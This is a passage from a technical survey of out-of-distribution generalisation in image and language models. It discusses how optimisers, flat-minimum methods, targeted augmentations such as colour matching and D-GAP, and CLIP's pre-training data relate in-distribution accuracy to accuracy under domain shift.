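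A second experiment comes closer to testing the nothing-else reading. In this artificial task, a linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. On the other 35, the SGD network still gave the right answers, but the Muon network did not.

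### Three shapes of return

Naganuma and colleagues also plotted OOD against ID accuracy for all their models, on the probit scale, and saw three shapes.

On DomainNet, OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy, as in Miller and colleagues' plots. The other DomainBed datasets, such as PACS, show increasing returns: the curve steepens at the top, where small gains in ID accuracy come with large gains in OOD accuracy. This resembles the vertical pattern that Wenzel and colleagues saw on some PACS pairs. CivilComments shows diminishing returns, and beyond some point further ID gains barely change OOD accuracy.

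All three shapes fit the claim that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises with in-distribution (ID) accuracy, but only the linear one fits the claim that the relationship is a straight line. If the return in OOD accuracy increases, a developer should keep tuning for the last half-point of ID accuracy. If it diminishes, that effort is mostly wasted, and a different optimiser may help more.

### Does this contradict the straight line?

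Miller and colleagues had found that changing optimiser settings only moves models along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift. The two results are compatible, because those settings did not include a switch from SGD to Adam.

The shifts also differed. Miller and colleagues used rebuilt test sets, artificial fog and satellite images from later years, while Naganuma and colleagues used new drawing styles, swapped backgrounds and demographic groups. Third, the CIFAR-10 networks started from random parameters, while most of the networks in the optimiser study started from pre-trained ones. Pre-training can't explain everything, since the networks for the Backgrounds Challenge had none and still differed by two points.

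The size of the effect may matter most, because most differences between optimisers are about one point, which is easy to miss when a line is fitted to Miller and colleagues' wide range of accuracies.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on language models in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on web text, using six optimisers, including Adam and Muon. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On new web text, the losses of the Adam and Muon models differed by a nearly constant 0.07 on both easy and hard passages. If the difference were exactly the same for every token, it would be the same on any other mixture of those tokens, so switching optimisers would change ID and OOD loss by equal amounts.

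The pattern held on a second collection of web text. It was weaker on academic papers and computer code, and absent on random tokens. For these shifted texts, the researchers varied both the network design and the optimiser, so the optimiser may not have caused all of the weakening. Changing the training data disrupted the pattern much more than changing the optimiser did. This supports the view that optimisers mostly move a model along the line when the shift is mild. But none of the six optimisers is SGD, so the experiment doesn't test the contrast that Naganuma and colleagues drew.

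### Muon on corrupted images and text

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested SGD in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and measured their accuracy on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Their "Adam" is AdamW, a common variant that shrinks the weights in a separate step.

| Accuracy on corrupted images | SGD | Adam | Muon |
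|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.85% | 28.49% | 32.17% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | 49.22% | 54.12% | 55.84% |

Muon had the highest average on both networks, though it led SGD by only 0.3 points on the ResNet-18. SGD beat Adam by 3.4 points on the ResNet-18, in line with Naganuma and colleagues, but lost to Adam by 4.9 points on the transformer. The general rule that non-adaptive optimisers are more robust therefore doesn't hold for transformers trained from scratch.

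Ruan and colleagues gave each optimiser the same network, data and training budget and tuned its settings separately. They did not compare models with equal accuracy on clean images, and their tables of results on corrupted images don't list clean accuracy. A classifier that is more accurate on clean images will usually be more accurate on corrupted ones too, so these results can't show whether Muon adds any effective robustness.

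The same problem affects their language models, which they tested on text with artificial typing errors. The smaller model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 39.70 with Adam and 37.89 with Muon, a difference of about 0.05 in loss. Zhang and colleagues measured a difference of 0.07 in loss on clean text with models of the same size. If Muon had a similar lead on clean text in this experiment, that would be enough to explain its advantage on text with typing errors.

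Ruan and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with idealised features, Muon separates the correct class from the closest competing class by a wider margin than Adam does at the same training loss, and for most of training by a wider margin than gradient descent. A wider margin should help a classifier tolerate noise, but the proof doesn't establish whether the same is true of the trained networks.

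### Between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution

Two optimisers can reach similar losses with quite different parameters. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with AdamW and Muon to validation losses of 3.51 and 3.48. In the layer they examined, the AdamW model's weights were concentrated in fewer directions. Its stable rank, a measure of how evenly a matrix spreads its strength across directions, was 61, compared with 140 for the Muon model.

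They then built a path of intermediate models between the two. They rearranged the second model's units to match the first's, joined the models with two straight segments, and trained the point where the segments meet. Loss on the training distribution stayed low along the whole path. The intermediate models did better than expected on text from a different source, and the researchers concluded that mixing optimisers in this way can improve out-of-distribution generalisation.

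"Expected" here means the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Suppose the AdamW model has an OOD loss of 5.0 and the Muon model 4.6. A model halfway along the path with a loss of 4.7 beats the average of 4.8, but the Muon model is still better. The middle of the path also received extra training. The OOD test used paths between AdamW and Muon models, so it doesn't show whether a path between two AdamW models would have worked equally well.

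### Flat minima: SAM and SWAD

Some training methods aim for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. The hope is that a change of domain shifts the loss surface slightly, and that a network in a wide, flat basin will still have a low loss afterwards. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters θ that minimise

max L(θ + β) over all β with ‖β‖ ≤ ρ,

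the highest loss within a distance ρ of θ. Finding that maximum exactly would be too expensive, so each step of SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g at θ.
2. Move uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖, which is roughly the worst point within reach.
3. Compute the gradient there, return to θ, and use that gradient for the update.

This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Schapiro and Zhao (2024) compared Adam with SAM and seven SAM variants on four domain shifts.

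| OOD accuracy | Adam | SAM | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.26% | 26.10% | 27.23% |
| Digits with shifted pixel values | 84.97% | 93.88% | 96.53% |
| Forest type, farther from water | 69.75% | 72.31% | 73.64% |
| School portraits from later years | 86.43% | 87.77% | 90.80% |

The reported average gain of 4.76% for SAM is relative. In percentage points, the average gain is 3.4, or 1.6 without the shifted pixel values. The reported 8.01% for the strongest variants is optimistic because it uses the variant with the best test accuracy on each dataset. SAM also ran with ten times Adam's step size. Adam's results on PACS changed drastically with the step size, so some of SAM's gain here could come from that difference.

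*Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also reports a clear advantage for SAM on OOD data, this time over SGD. When the researchers combined the predictions of several networks, SGD nearly matched SAM on ID test data. If SAM still leads on OOD data in that case, its benefit goes beyond ID accuracy.

SWAD, which Cha and colleagues proposed in 2021, looks for flat minima by averaging the model's parameters over many consecutive steps of ordinary training. The average is likely to lie nearer the middle of a flat region than the parameters from any single step. Later work supports averaging, which was the most valuable part of ERM++, but that doesn't establish that flatness is why it helps.

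Even without a domain shift, flatness may be a poor guide for choosing between optimisers. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares sharpness with the gap between training and test performance. With a fixed step size, among solutions from the same optimiser, sharper ones tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for SGD. But sharpness did not predict which optimisers had larger gaps. With a step-size schedule, Muon's solutions were sharper than those of SGD and Adam, yet a normalised version of Muon had the highest accuracy, 94% against 92% for the other two.

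## Generic and targeted data augmentation

Flat minima also offer one explanation of why data augmentation helps. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, consider augmentations that produce images all around each original, at small distances. They prove that fitting these images can rule out sharp minima. They also derive a bound under which, with high probability, the OOD error is at most the sum of

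1. the error on the augmented training images,
2. half the distance between the old and new distributions, and
3. a term that shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider neighbourhood of each image.

This bound uses the same distance as the classical bound, so it is just as uninformative for camera traps. Augmentation leaves that distance unchanged and improves only the last term, which comes from having limited training data. An augmentation that works this way is a general regulariser, so it should also raise in-distribution accuracy.

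An augmentation can also improve OOD accuracy by varying what changes between domains. For example, if hospitals stain their tissue slides in different shades, randomly shifting the shades makes a network rely less on them. This may leave ID accuracy unchanged or lower it. So a general regulariser should move a model along the line that relates OOD to ID accuracy, while an augmentation that matches the shift could move it above the line.

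### Colour matching from 0% to 100%

Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, tested an augmentation that gives one training image the colour statistics of another, randomly chosen one. In each of the red, green and blue channels, a pixel value x becomes

x′ = (x − μ₁) × σ₂/σ₁ + μ₂,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the first image, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those in the second. Suppose the red channel has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20 in the first image, and 160 and 30 in the second. A red value of 140 then becomes 190. The shapes in the image stay the same, except where values hit the limits of the colour range.

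The team trained a DenseNet-121 on 19 medical datasets and varied the probability of recolouring from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. Twelve of the datasets have in-distribution test sets, and the other seven test the network on a new hospital, stain, microscope, eye camera or range of skin tones. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Probability of recolouring | ID average, 12 datasets | OOD average, 7 datasets |
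|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% | 39.5% |
| 30% | 79.5% | 54.4% |
| 100% | 75.8% | 53.6% |

The ID and OOD averages both peaked at 30% recolouring. Up to that point the results fit the direction reading, although the ID gain of 0.8 points is not much larger than the variation between runs. From 30% to full recolouring, the ID average fell by 3.7 points, while the OOD average fell by 0.8, which is within the variation between runs. Compared with no recolouring, full recolouring lowered the ID average by 2.9 points and raised the OOD average by 14, contrary to the direction reading.

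The results fit the line reading less well. As recolouring increases, the ID average rises from 78.7% to 79.5% and then falls to 75.8%, so it must pass 78.7% again somewhere above 30% recolouring. The OOD average there is about 54%, against 39.5% without recolouring, whereas a single line would give the same OOD accuracy at both points.

However, the two averages come from different datasets. Eight of the twelve ID datasets contain greyscale images, such as X-rays, and the augmentation can change only their brightness and contrast. The sweep has no ID scores for the seven shifted tasks, where ID accuracy may have risen along with OOD accuracy. The sweep is therefore suggestive evidence against both readings, and a stronger test needs ID and OOD scores for the same task.

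Almost all of the OOD gain came from four tasks in which the stain, microscope or cell preparation changed. On tumour slides from a new hospital, for example, accuracy rose from 63% to 93%. It barely changed for eye photographs from a new camera, where it was close to chance with or without the augmentation.

Doerrich and colleagues also compared colour matching, at 30%, with generic augmentations. The OOD column below averages their scores on the seven shifted tasks.

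| Augmentation | ID average | OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 40% |
| Random erasing of patches | 79% | 37% |
| Conversion to grey | 65% | 42% |
| AugMix | 79% | 46% |
| Random colour changes | 78% | 51% |
| RandAugment | 81% | 52% |
| Colour matching | 79% | 54% |

RandAugment behaved like a general regulariser and raised both the ID and OOD averages. But four of the seven rows have an ID average of 79%, and their OOD averages range from 37% to 54%. Someone choosing by ID average would pick RandAugment, which is a good choice but not the best. The comparison slightly favours colour matching, because the generic methods ran with default settings, while the team chose the 30% setting for colour matching after seeing test scores. That choice matters little for the OOD average, which barely changes above 30%.

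The trade-off also appears outside medicine. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) reports that its augmentation improved attack detection in shifted network traffic but could slightly lower in-distribution performance.

### Choosing what to vary and what to keep

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, asked which features an augmentation should change. They divide the contents of an input into four kinds, which camera traps illustrate:

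- the animal itself, which predicts the species everywhere;
- noise, such as the direction the animal faces, which depends on neither the species nor the camera;
- the habitat, which differs between cameras but still helps to predict the species at new ones;
- incidental background details, such as the number of trees, which differ between cameras and predict nothing at new ones.

Generic augmentations mostly vary the noise. Methods for full domain invariance are designed to remove everything that differs between camera traps, including the habitat. A targeted augmentation varies the incidental details but keeps the habitat, which helps identify animals that are blurred or half hidden, as they often are in camera-trap pictures. For example, a savanna in the background makes an elephant more likely.

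The researchers built or adopted one such augmentation for each of three datasets. They assembled BirdCalls themselves from recordings of 31 bird species by 12 microphones, and kept the recordings from three of the microphones for the OOD test.

| Dataset | What the augmentation changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | the background, by pasting the animal onto an empty training photograph | the habitat, by using only cameras that also saw that species |
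| Camelyon17 | the colour of the stains | the shapes of the cells, which reflect the stage of the cancer |
| BirdCalls | background noise and recording level, by pasting the call onto a recording without birds | regional sounds such as insects, by using only recordings from the same region |

The next table gives ID and OOD scores, as accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for the other two datasets. MixUp blends two inputs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another.

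| Augmentation | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD | BirdCalls ID | BirdCalls OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 30.2 | 89.3 | 65.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| MixUp | 45.5 | 28.9 | 86.9 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 26.3 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 84.7 | 60.9 | – | – |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 94.9 | 75.3 | – | – |
| Noise reduction | – | – | – | – | 75.4 | 31.6 |
| Random frequency filters | – | – | – | – | 71.2 | 31.8 |
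| Targeted | 50.2 | 36.5 | 96.7 | 90.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

The targeted augmentation beat the best generic one by 3.2 points OOD on iWildCam, 15.2 on Camelyon17 and 6.0 on BirdCalls. It also had the highest ID score in the table on each dataset, which is consistent with ID and OOD performance improving together. On iWildCam, Gao and colleagues compared the results with the line Miller and colleagues had fitted. Generic augmentations moved the network along the line, while the targeted one moved it above the line. The improvement was modest. Extrapolating from the results with no augmentation and with RandAugment gives an OOD score of about 35.0 at the targeted network's ID score, and the targeted network scored 36.5.

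BirdCalls provides clearer evidence that OOD performance doesn't depend on ID performance alone. Noise reduction and the targeted augmentation have nearly the same ID score, but their OOD scores differ by 6.2 points, with standard errors of about one point each. MixUp raised the ID score by four points, while the OOD score fell slightly.

To check that the habitat matters, the team removed the restriction on backgrounds. When they pasted animals onto empty photographs from any training camera, the OOD score on iWildCam fell from 36.5 to 34.7 and the ID score from 50.2 to 47.1. When they pasted bird calls onto recordings from any region, the OOD score fell from 37.8 to 33.7 while the ID score stayed about the same (75.6 and 76.0), so the benefit of keeping the regions apart appeared only in the OOD score.

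The gains are smaller with a stronger backbone. For a large CLIP model, targeted augmentation raised the OOD score on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5 and the ID score from 55.6 to 56.6. On Camelyon17, OOD accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.1%, and ID accuracy was almost unchanged at 99.4%.

### Why more images do not replace more domains

Gao and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model that has unlimited data from each training domain but only D training domains. Let p be the number of features that differ between domains, and let C be the extra OOD error of a model that ignores all of them. The extra error is measured against the best possible linear model. If D is smaller than p, a model trained without augmentation has an expected extra error of at least

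C × (1 − D/p).

In the simulations, 505 features differ between domains (p = 505), of which five are useful and 500 are spurious. With 100 training domains, the extra error is at least 80% of C. Data from 100 cameras can determine at most 100 combinations of the 505 features, and taking more photographs with the same cameras doesn't raise that limit.

Generic augmentation has the same lower limit in this setting, because it adds variety within domains but no new domains. Full domain invariance has an extra error of exactly C, regardless of the number of domains. Targeted augmentation removes the 500 spurious features, leaving only five features to learn. Once there are enough domains, its extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

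In the simulations, generic augmentation reduced both ID and OOD error when there were only 5,000 examples in total, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. With 100,000 examples, it did not reduce OOD error. This only partly matches the results of Wenzel and colleagues, in which generic augmentation raised OOD accuracy even with the full data, probably because some of the distortions resemble real shifts.

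Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, found another possible limit on generic augmentation. Training on one random augmentation can distort features learned from another, and reducing this distortion improved accuracy on new domains.

### An augmentation that finds its own target

Targeted augmentation needs someone who knows the dataset, and pasting animals also requires their outlines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, tried to avoid both requirements. Their method uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude, which mostly carries colour, contrast and texture, and a phase, which mostly carries shapes. D-GAP works in four steps:

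1. Compute how strongly the network's loss on an image depends on each amplitude.
2. Mix in amplitudes from an image of another domain, most heavily where the loss is most sensitive.
3. Rebuild the image with its original phase.
4. Blend in some of the other image's pixels, to restore detail.

D-GAP is based on the idea that the amplitudes a network is most sensitive to often reflect its training domain. The table compares D-GAP with the same training procedure without augmentation and with the best generic augmentation that Wang and colleagues tested. In Galaxy10, the task is to classify galaxies by shape, and the training and test images come from different telescopes.

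| Dataset | ID, none | ID, D-GAP | OOD, none | OOD, best generic | OOD, D-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 46.4 | 51.9 | 31.2 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 92.3 | 98.6 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 96.4 |
| BirdCalls | 73.1 | 75.4 | 30.1 | 35.1 | 40.7 |
| Galaxy10 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 54.3 | 74.1 | 83.4 |

The best generic alternatives to D-GAP also mix images, either by mixing their amplitudes or by using their content to guide the mixing. RandAugment, CutMix and MixUp also did worse than D-GAP. Wang and colleagues took the settings for these baselines from earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, who reported OOD scores on iWildCam of 33.3 for RandAugment, 28.4 for CutMix and 28.9 for MixUp, compared with 36.8 for D-GAP.

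On Camelyon17 the corresponding scores are 75.3, 60.9 and 69.4, compared with 96.4, but most of that lead does not come from augmentation. Without any augmentation, Wang and colleagues reached 91.4 with a pre-trained network, while Gao and colleagues reached 65.2 with a network trained from random parameters.

Their ablation adds to the evidence from BirdCalls. Mixing only the amplitudes left the ID score almost unchanged (73.1 to 73.4) but raised the OOD score from 30.1 to 37.6. Mixing only the pixels raised the ID score more, to 75.2, but the OOD score only to 32.4. The sensitivity map matters less. With a fixed mask that mixed only the low frequencies, OOD scores were 0.3 to 2.9 points lower than with the full method.

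### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), using new test sets. One of these, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Another contains 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. For a third, they trained networks to recognise types of business from Street View pictures of North American storefronts, then tested them on French ones.

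They also introduced DeepAugment, which randomly alters the weights and activations of a network built to reproduce or sharpen images, then passes each training image through it to produce a distorted picture of the same object. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50.

| Augmentation | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Storefronts, North America | Storefronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
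| None | 92.1% | 36.1% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| Speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | 71.5% | 42.6% |
| Painting styles | 91.1% | 41.5% | 70.1% | 40.7% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 69.5% | 40.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | – | – |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on renditions by 10.7 points and left in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged, which is strong evidence against the view that only in-distribution accuracy affects accuracy under shift. The combination also gave the best results on artificial corruptions and on naturally blurry photographs, although neither augmentation uses the test corruptions. So methods that improve accuracy on synthetic corruptions can also improve it under natural shifts.

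These gains did not carry over to France. Every augmentation that lowered accuracy in North America also lowered it in France, and AugMix, the only one that raised accuracy in North America, raised it slightly in France. Hendrycks and colleagues found much the same on photographs of clothes with a new viewpoint, zoom or degree of occlusion, where no method improved out-of-distribution performance much beyond what its in-distribution performance explained. The same augmentations thus lifted networks above the trend on one shift but moved them roughly along it on others.

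This is probably because these augmentations vary texture, and drawings and blurry pictures differ from photographs in texture. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, which none of the distortions imitates. Real training images can have the same effect as augmentation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP had much higher effective robustness on ImageNet-R when it was trained on renditions than when it was trained on natural images, while the choice made little difference for natural-image shifts.

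### Does targeting use knowledge of the test domain?

Gao and colleagues did not use test data to build or tune their targeted augmentations, so direct access to it does not explain why those augmentations succeeded. All the backgrounds and recordings they pasted came from training domains, and the stain augmentation came from earlier medical work. They chose settings for iWildCam and Camelyon17 on cameras and a hospital that appear in neither the training nor the test data, and for BirdCalls on in-distribution data. They chose settings for the generic methods on the same data.

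But the designers knew what kind of shift to expect. They knew that stains differ between hospitals, and that an animal seen at one camera is likely to appear in similar habitats elsewhere. In BirdCalls, the three test microphones are also in the same three regions as the training microphones. An augmentation that ties each species to its region would probably help less, and might even reduce accuracy, on recordings from a new region.

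This knowledge explains how the network can depart from the linear trend between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues' theorem assumes that training contains no information about the direction of the shift. A targeted augmentation supplies some, so its success is consistent with the theorem. But its success contradicts the claim that nothing besides in-distribution accuracy affects accuracy under shift, because that claim makes no exception for training choices informed by knowledge of the shift.

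The objection applies more strongly to some of the D-GAP results. On iWildCam, Camelyon17 and BirdCalls, Wang and colleagues mixed only images from the training domains. On Galaxy10, they had training images from only one telescope and mixed in unlabelled images from the test set. The gain from 54.3% to 83.4% therefore applies to a developer who has unlabelled images from the new telescope, and is little evidence of how well the method would work on a telescope whose images were not used in training.

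## Better backbones, their pre-training data and fine-tuning

Pre-training can also expose a network to the new domain, because a large image collection may already include examples of it. This effect is hard to isolate because switching backbones usually changes the architecture, parameter count and pre-training data together, as in Wenzel and colleagues' comparison.

### ImageNet pre-training and the line

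Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from random parameters with networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the same task. Pre-training raised both ID and OOD accuracy. For CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, both groups fell on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy, so pre-training raised OOD accuracy only as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicted. For the wildlife photographs, the pre-trained networks fell on a different line, and the strength of the penalty on large weights also affected the trend.

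Miller and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that viewpoint explains the difference. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which may help models recognize animals at a new camera, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above.

They also tried zero-shot classification, which uses a pre-trained network without any training on the task. ImageNet includes the CIFAR-10 classes, so an ImageNet network can label CIFAR-10 images if its answers are limited to those classes. These networks fell on a different line, with a smaller drop in accuracy from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 than usual. Since they were trained on neither dataset, their drop suggests that CIFAR-10.2 is somewhat harder. The rest of the usual drop probably comes from training on CIFAR-10.

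### Where CLIP's effective robustness comes from

Zero-shot CLIP compares an image with a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the closest match. OpenAI's original CLIP models lose about six points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, half as much as most ImageNet models. OpenAI found that architecture and size did not affect CLIP's effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, examines five other possible causes of this robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Earlier subsampling experiments had ruled out the number of images.

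One study tested whether training on captions makes CLIP more robust to domain shift. It recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained CLIP on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. At a given in-distribution accuracy, both kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy under shift, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

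They then removed almost all of the language from YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. They pre-trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

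The last two candidates, the choice of phrases and contrastive training, also failed. In more than a hundred tests with different phrases, any gain in effective robustness was no larger than mixing in random guesses would produce. Contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness.

This is strong evidence that the choice of training images matters most. It also contradicts the view that OOD accuracy depends only on in-distribution accuracy, since models with equal ImageNet accuracy can differ in OOD accuracy. It doesn't establish which property of the images is responsible. Fang and colleagues credit diversity, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity separately. The source website can't be the full explanation, because much of ImageNet also comes from Flickr.

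### Removing the closest images

CLIP's training data may contain near-copies of the test images. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. The ImageNet training set has near-duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate there, but 35% of those without a similar image.

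Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this explanation by retraining CLIP without the closest images:

1. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP features.
2. For each test sketch, they found its closest match in the ImageNet training set.
3. They removed every CLIP training image that was closer to the sketch than that match.
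4. They trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (68.7% to 68.3%). An ordinary ImageNet model with that ID accuracy would get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP's effective robustness therefore fell from roughly 36 points to 31, so the closest images explain only a small part of that robustness.

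However, the filter left many other sketches in the training data. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from drawings of other objects, or from less similar drawings of the same ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not try to remove all sketches because it is unclear whether some images count, such as tattoos or a photograph of an object with a small drawing on it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports that training on renditions helped CLIP on ImageNet-R, which suggests that experience with the style matters a great deal.

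The amount of pre-training data alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with 200 million images and could remove the 100 million least similar to a test set without lowering accuracy on it. Removing the most similar images first lowered accuracy much faster than removing images at random.

### Splitting the benchmarks by alignment

All of these CLIP results are zero-shot. In domain generalisation, researchers usually fine-tune the backbone on several domains first, and a high score could come from the pre-training or from what the network learned in fine-tuning. To separate the two, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, by Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, divides the test images by how well the backbone matched them to their labels before fine-tuning. If f(x) is the backbone's feature vector for an image x and g(y) its feature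 vector for a phrase naming the correct class y, the alignment score is

(f(x) · g(y)) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(y)‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The backbone was OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on LAION-400M. Teterwak and colleagues discarded images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images with scores above 0.4, which often contained the name of the class in writing. They split the rest at 0.21, about where accuracy began to climb.

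The table compares five ways of using this backbone. CLIPood fine-tunes using CLIP's text features and averages the resulting weights with the pre-trained ones. MIRO + MPA keeps the features close to the pre-trained ones and averages the weights during training. The last row is a reference model that was also trained on images from the test domain.

| Accuracy (%) | OfficeHome, high alignment | OfficeHome, low | PACS, high | PACS, low | TerraIncognita, high | TerraIncognita, low |
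|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 88.9 | 48.1 | 98.5 | 81.4 | 36.8 | 4.5 |
| ERM | 78.1 | 42.9 | 87.1 | 76.9 | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIPood | 90.9 | 63.9 | 97.7 | 87.2 | 63.5 | 19.9 |
| MIRO + MPA | 90.7 | 60.0 | 98.1 | 87.8 | 62.6 | 24.9 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 88.5 | 61.9 | 97.8 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 83.2 |

With MIRO + MPA, accuracy is 30.7 points lower on the low-alignment part of OfficeHome than on the high-alignment part. The same gap on PACS is 10.3 points. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly use pre-trained features and learn few new ones that generalise.

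The OfficeHome results complicate this conclusion, because the reference model reached only 61.9% on the low-alignment images despite training on their domain. These images are therefore hard for reasons other than domain shift. The labelled object in them tends to be small or among many other things. On PACS, the reference model's gap is about half that of MIRO + MPA. TerraIncognita supports the conclusion much better, because training on the test cameras raised accuracy on low-alignment images to 83.2%, far above any method without that training.

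Teterwak and colleagues call the two parts "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but the alignment score doesn't measure whether similar images appeared in the pre-training data. They found that a test image's similarity to its closest LAION image predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much less well than alignment did.

### What "out-of-distribution" means for a pre-trained backbone

The convention of ignoring pre-training data when calling a test OOD suits a developer who wants to know which backbone will classify sketches best. But it is misleading if the developer takes a high score on sketches as evidence that the network will do well on a domain that is rare online, such as images from a new microscope.

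A stricter definition would require the domain to be absent from the pre-training data as well. This is hard to check, because some large datasets are private and, as the tattoo example shows, the boundaries between domains are unclear. Under the stricter definition, much of CLIP's success on sketches would no longer count as OOD accuracy.

Photographs, as well as sketches, provide evidence against the nothing-else reading. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. LAION's closest matches to these photographs are about as similar to them as ImageNet's are. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the LAION images that were closer than ImageNet's closest matches, CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet stayed at about 44%, so near-copies don't explain its effective robustness there.

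### Model size on PACS

Larger backbones usually do better on PACS, though the reason is hard to isolate. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues froze backbones from three families and trained a linear classifier on their features, leaving out each domain in turn. The letters S, B and L stand for small, base and large vision transformers, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into.

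| Backbone | Sketches | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 87.0% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| CLIP B/16 | 90.9% | 99.7% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| CLIP L/14 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2 S/14 | 79.8% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| DINOv2 B/14 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| DINOv2 L/14 | 92.3% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 96.1% |
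| DINOv3 S/16 | 85.1% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| DINOv3 B/16 | 93.6% | 79.6% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| DINOv3 L/16 | 96.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 99.1% | 95.4% |

DINOv2 gives the cleanest comparison of model sizes because its patch size stays the same. Its average error fell from 12.4% with the small model to 3.9% with the large one. The first two CLIP models are both base size, so the difference between their results reflects smaller patches.

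DINOv3's base model did slightly worse than its small one because it scored low on photographs. The low score may be due more to the classifier than to the features. When Zhu and colleagues also gave the classifier a short description of each image's style, accuracy on photographs rose from 79.6% to 90.8%.

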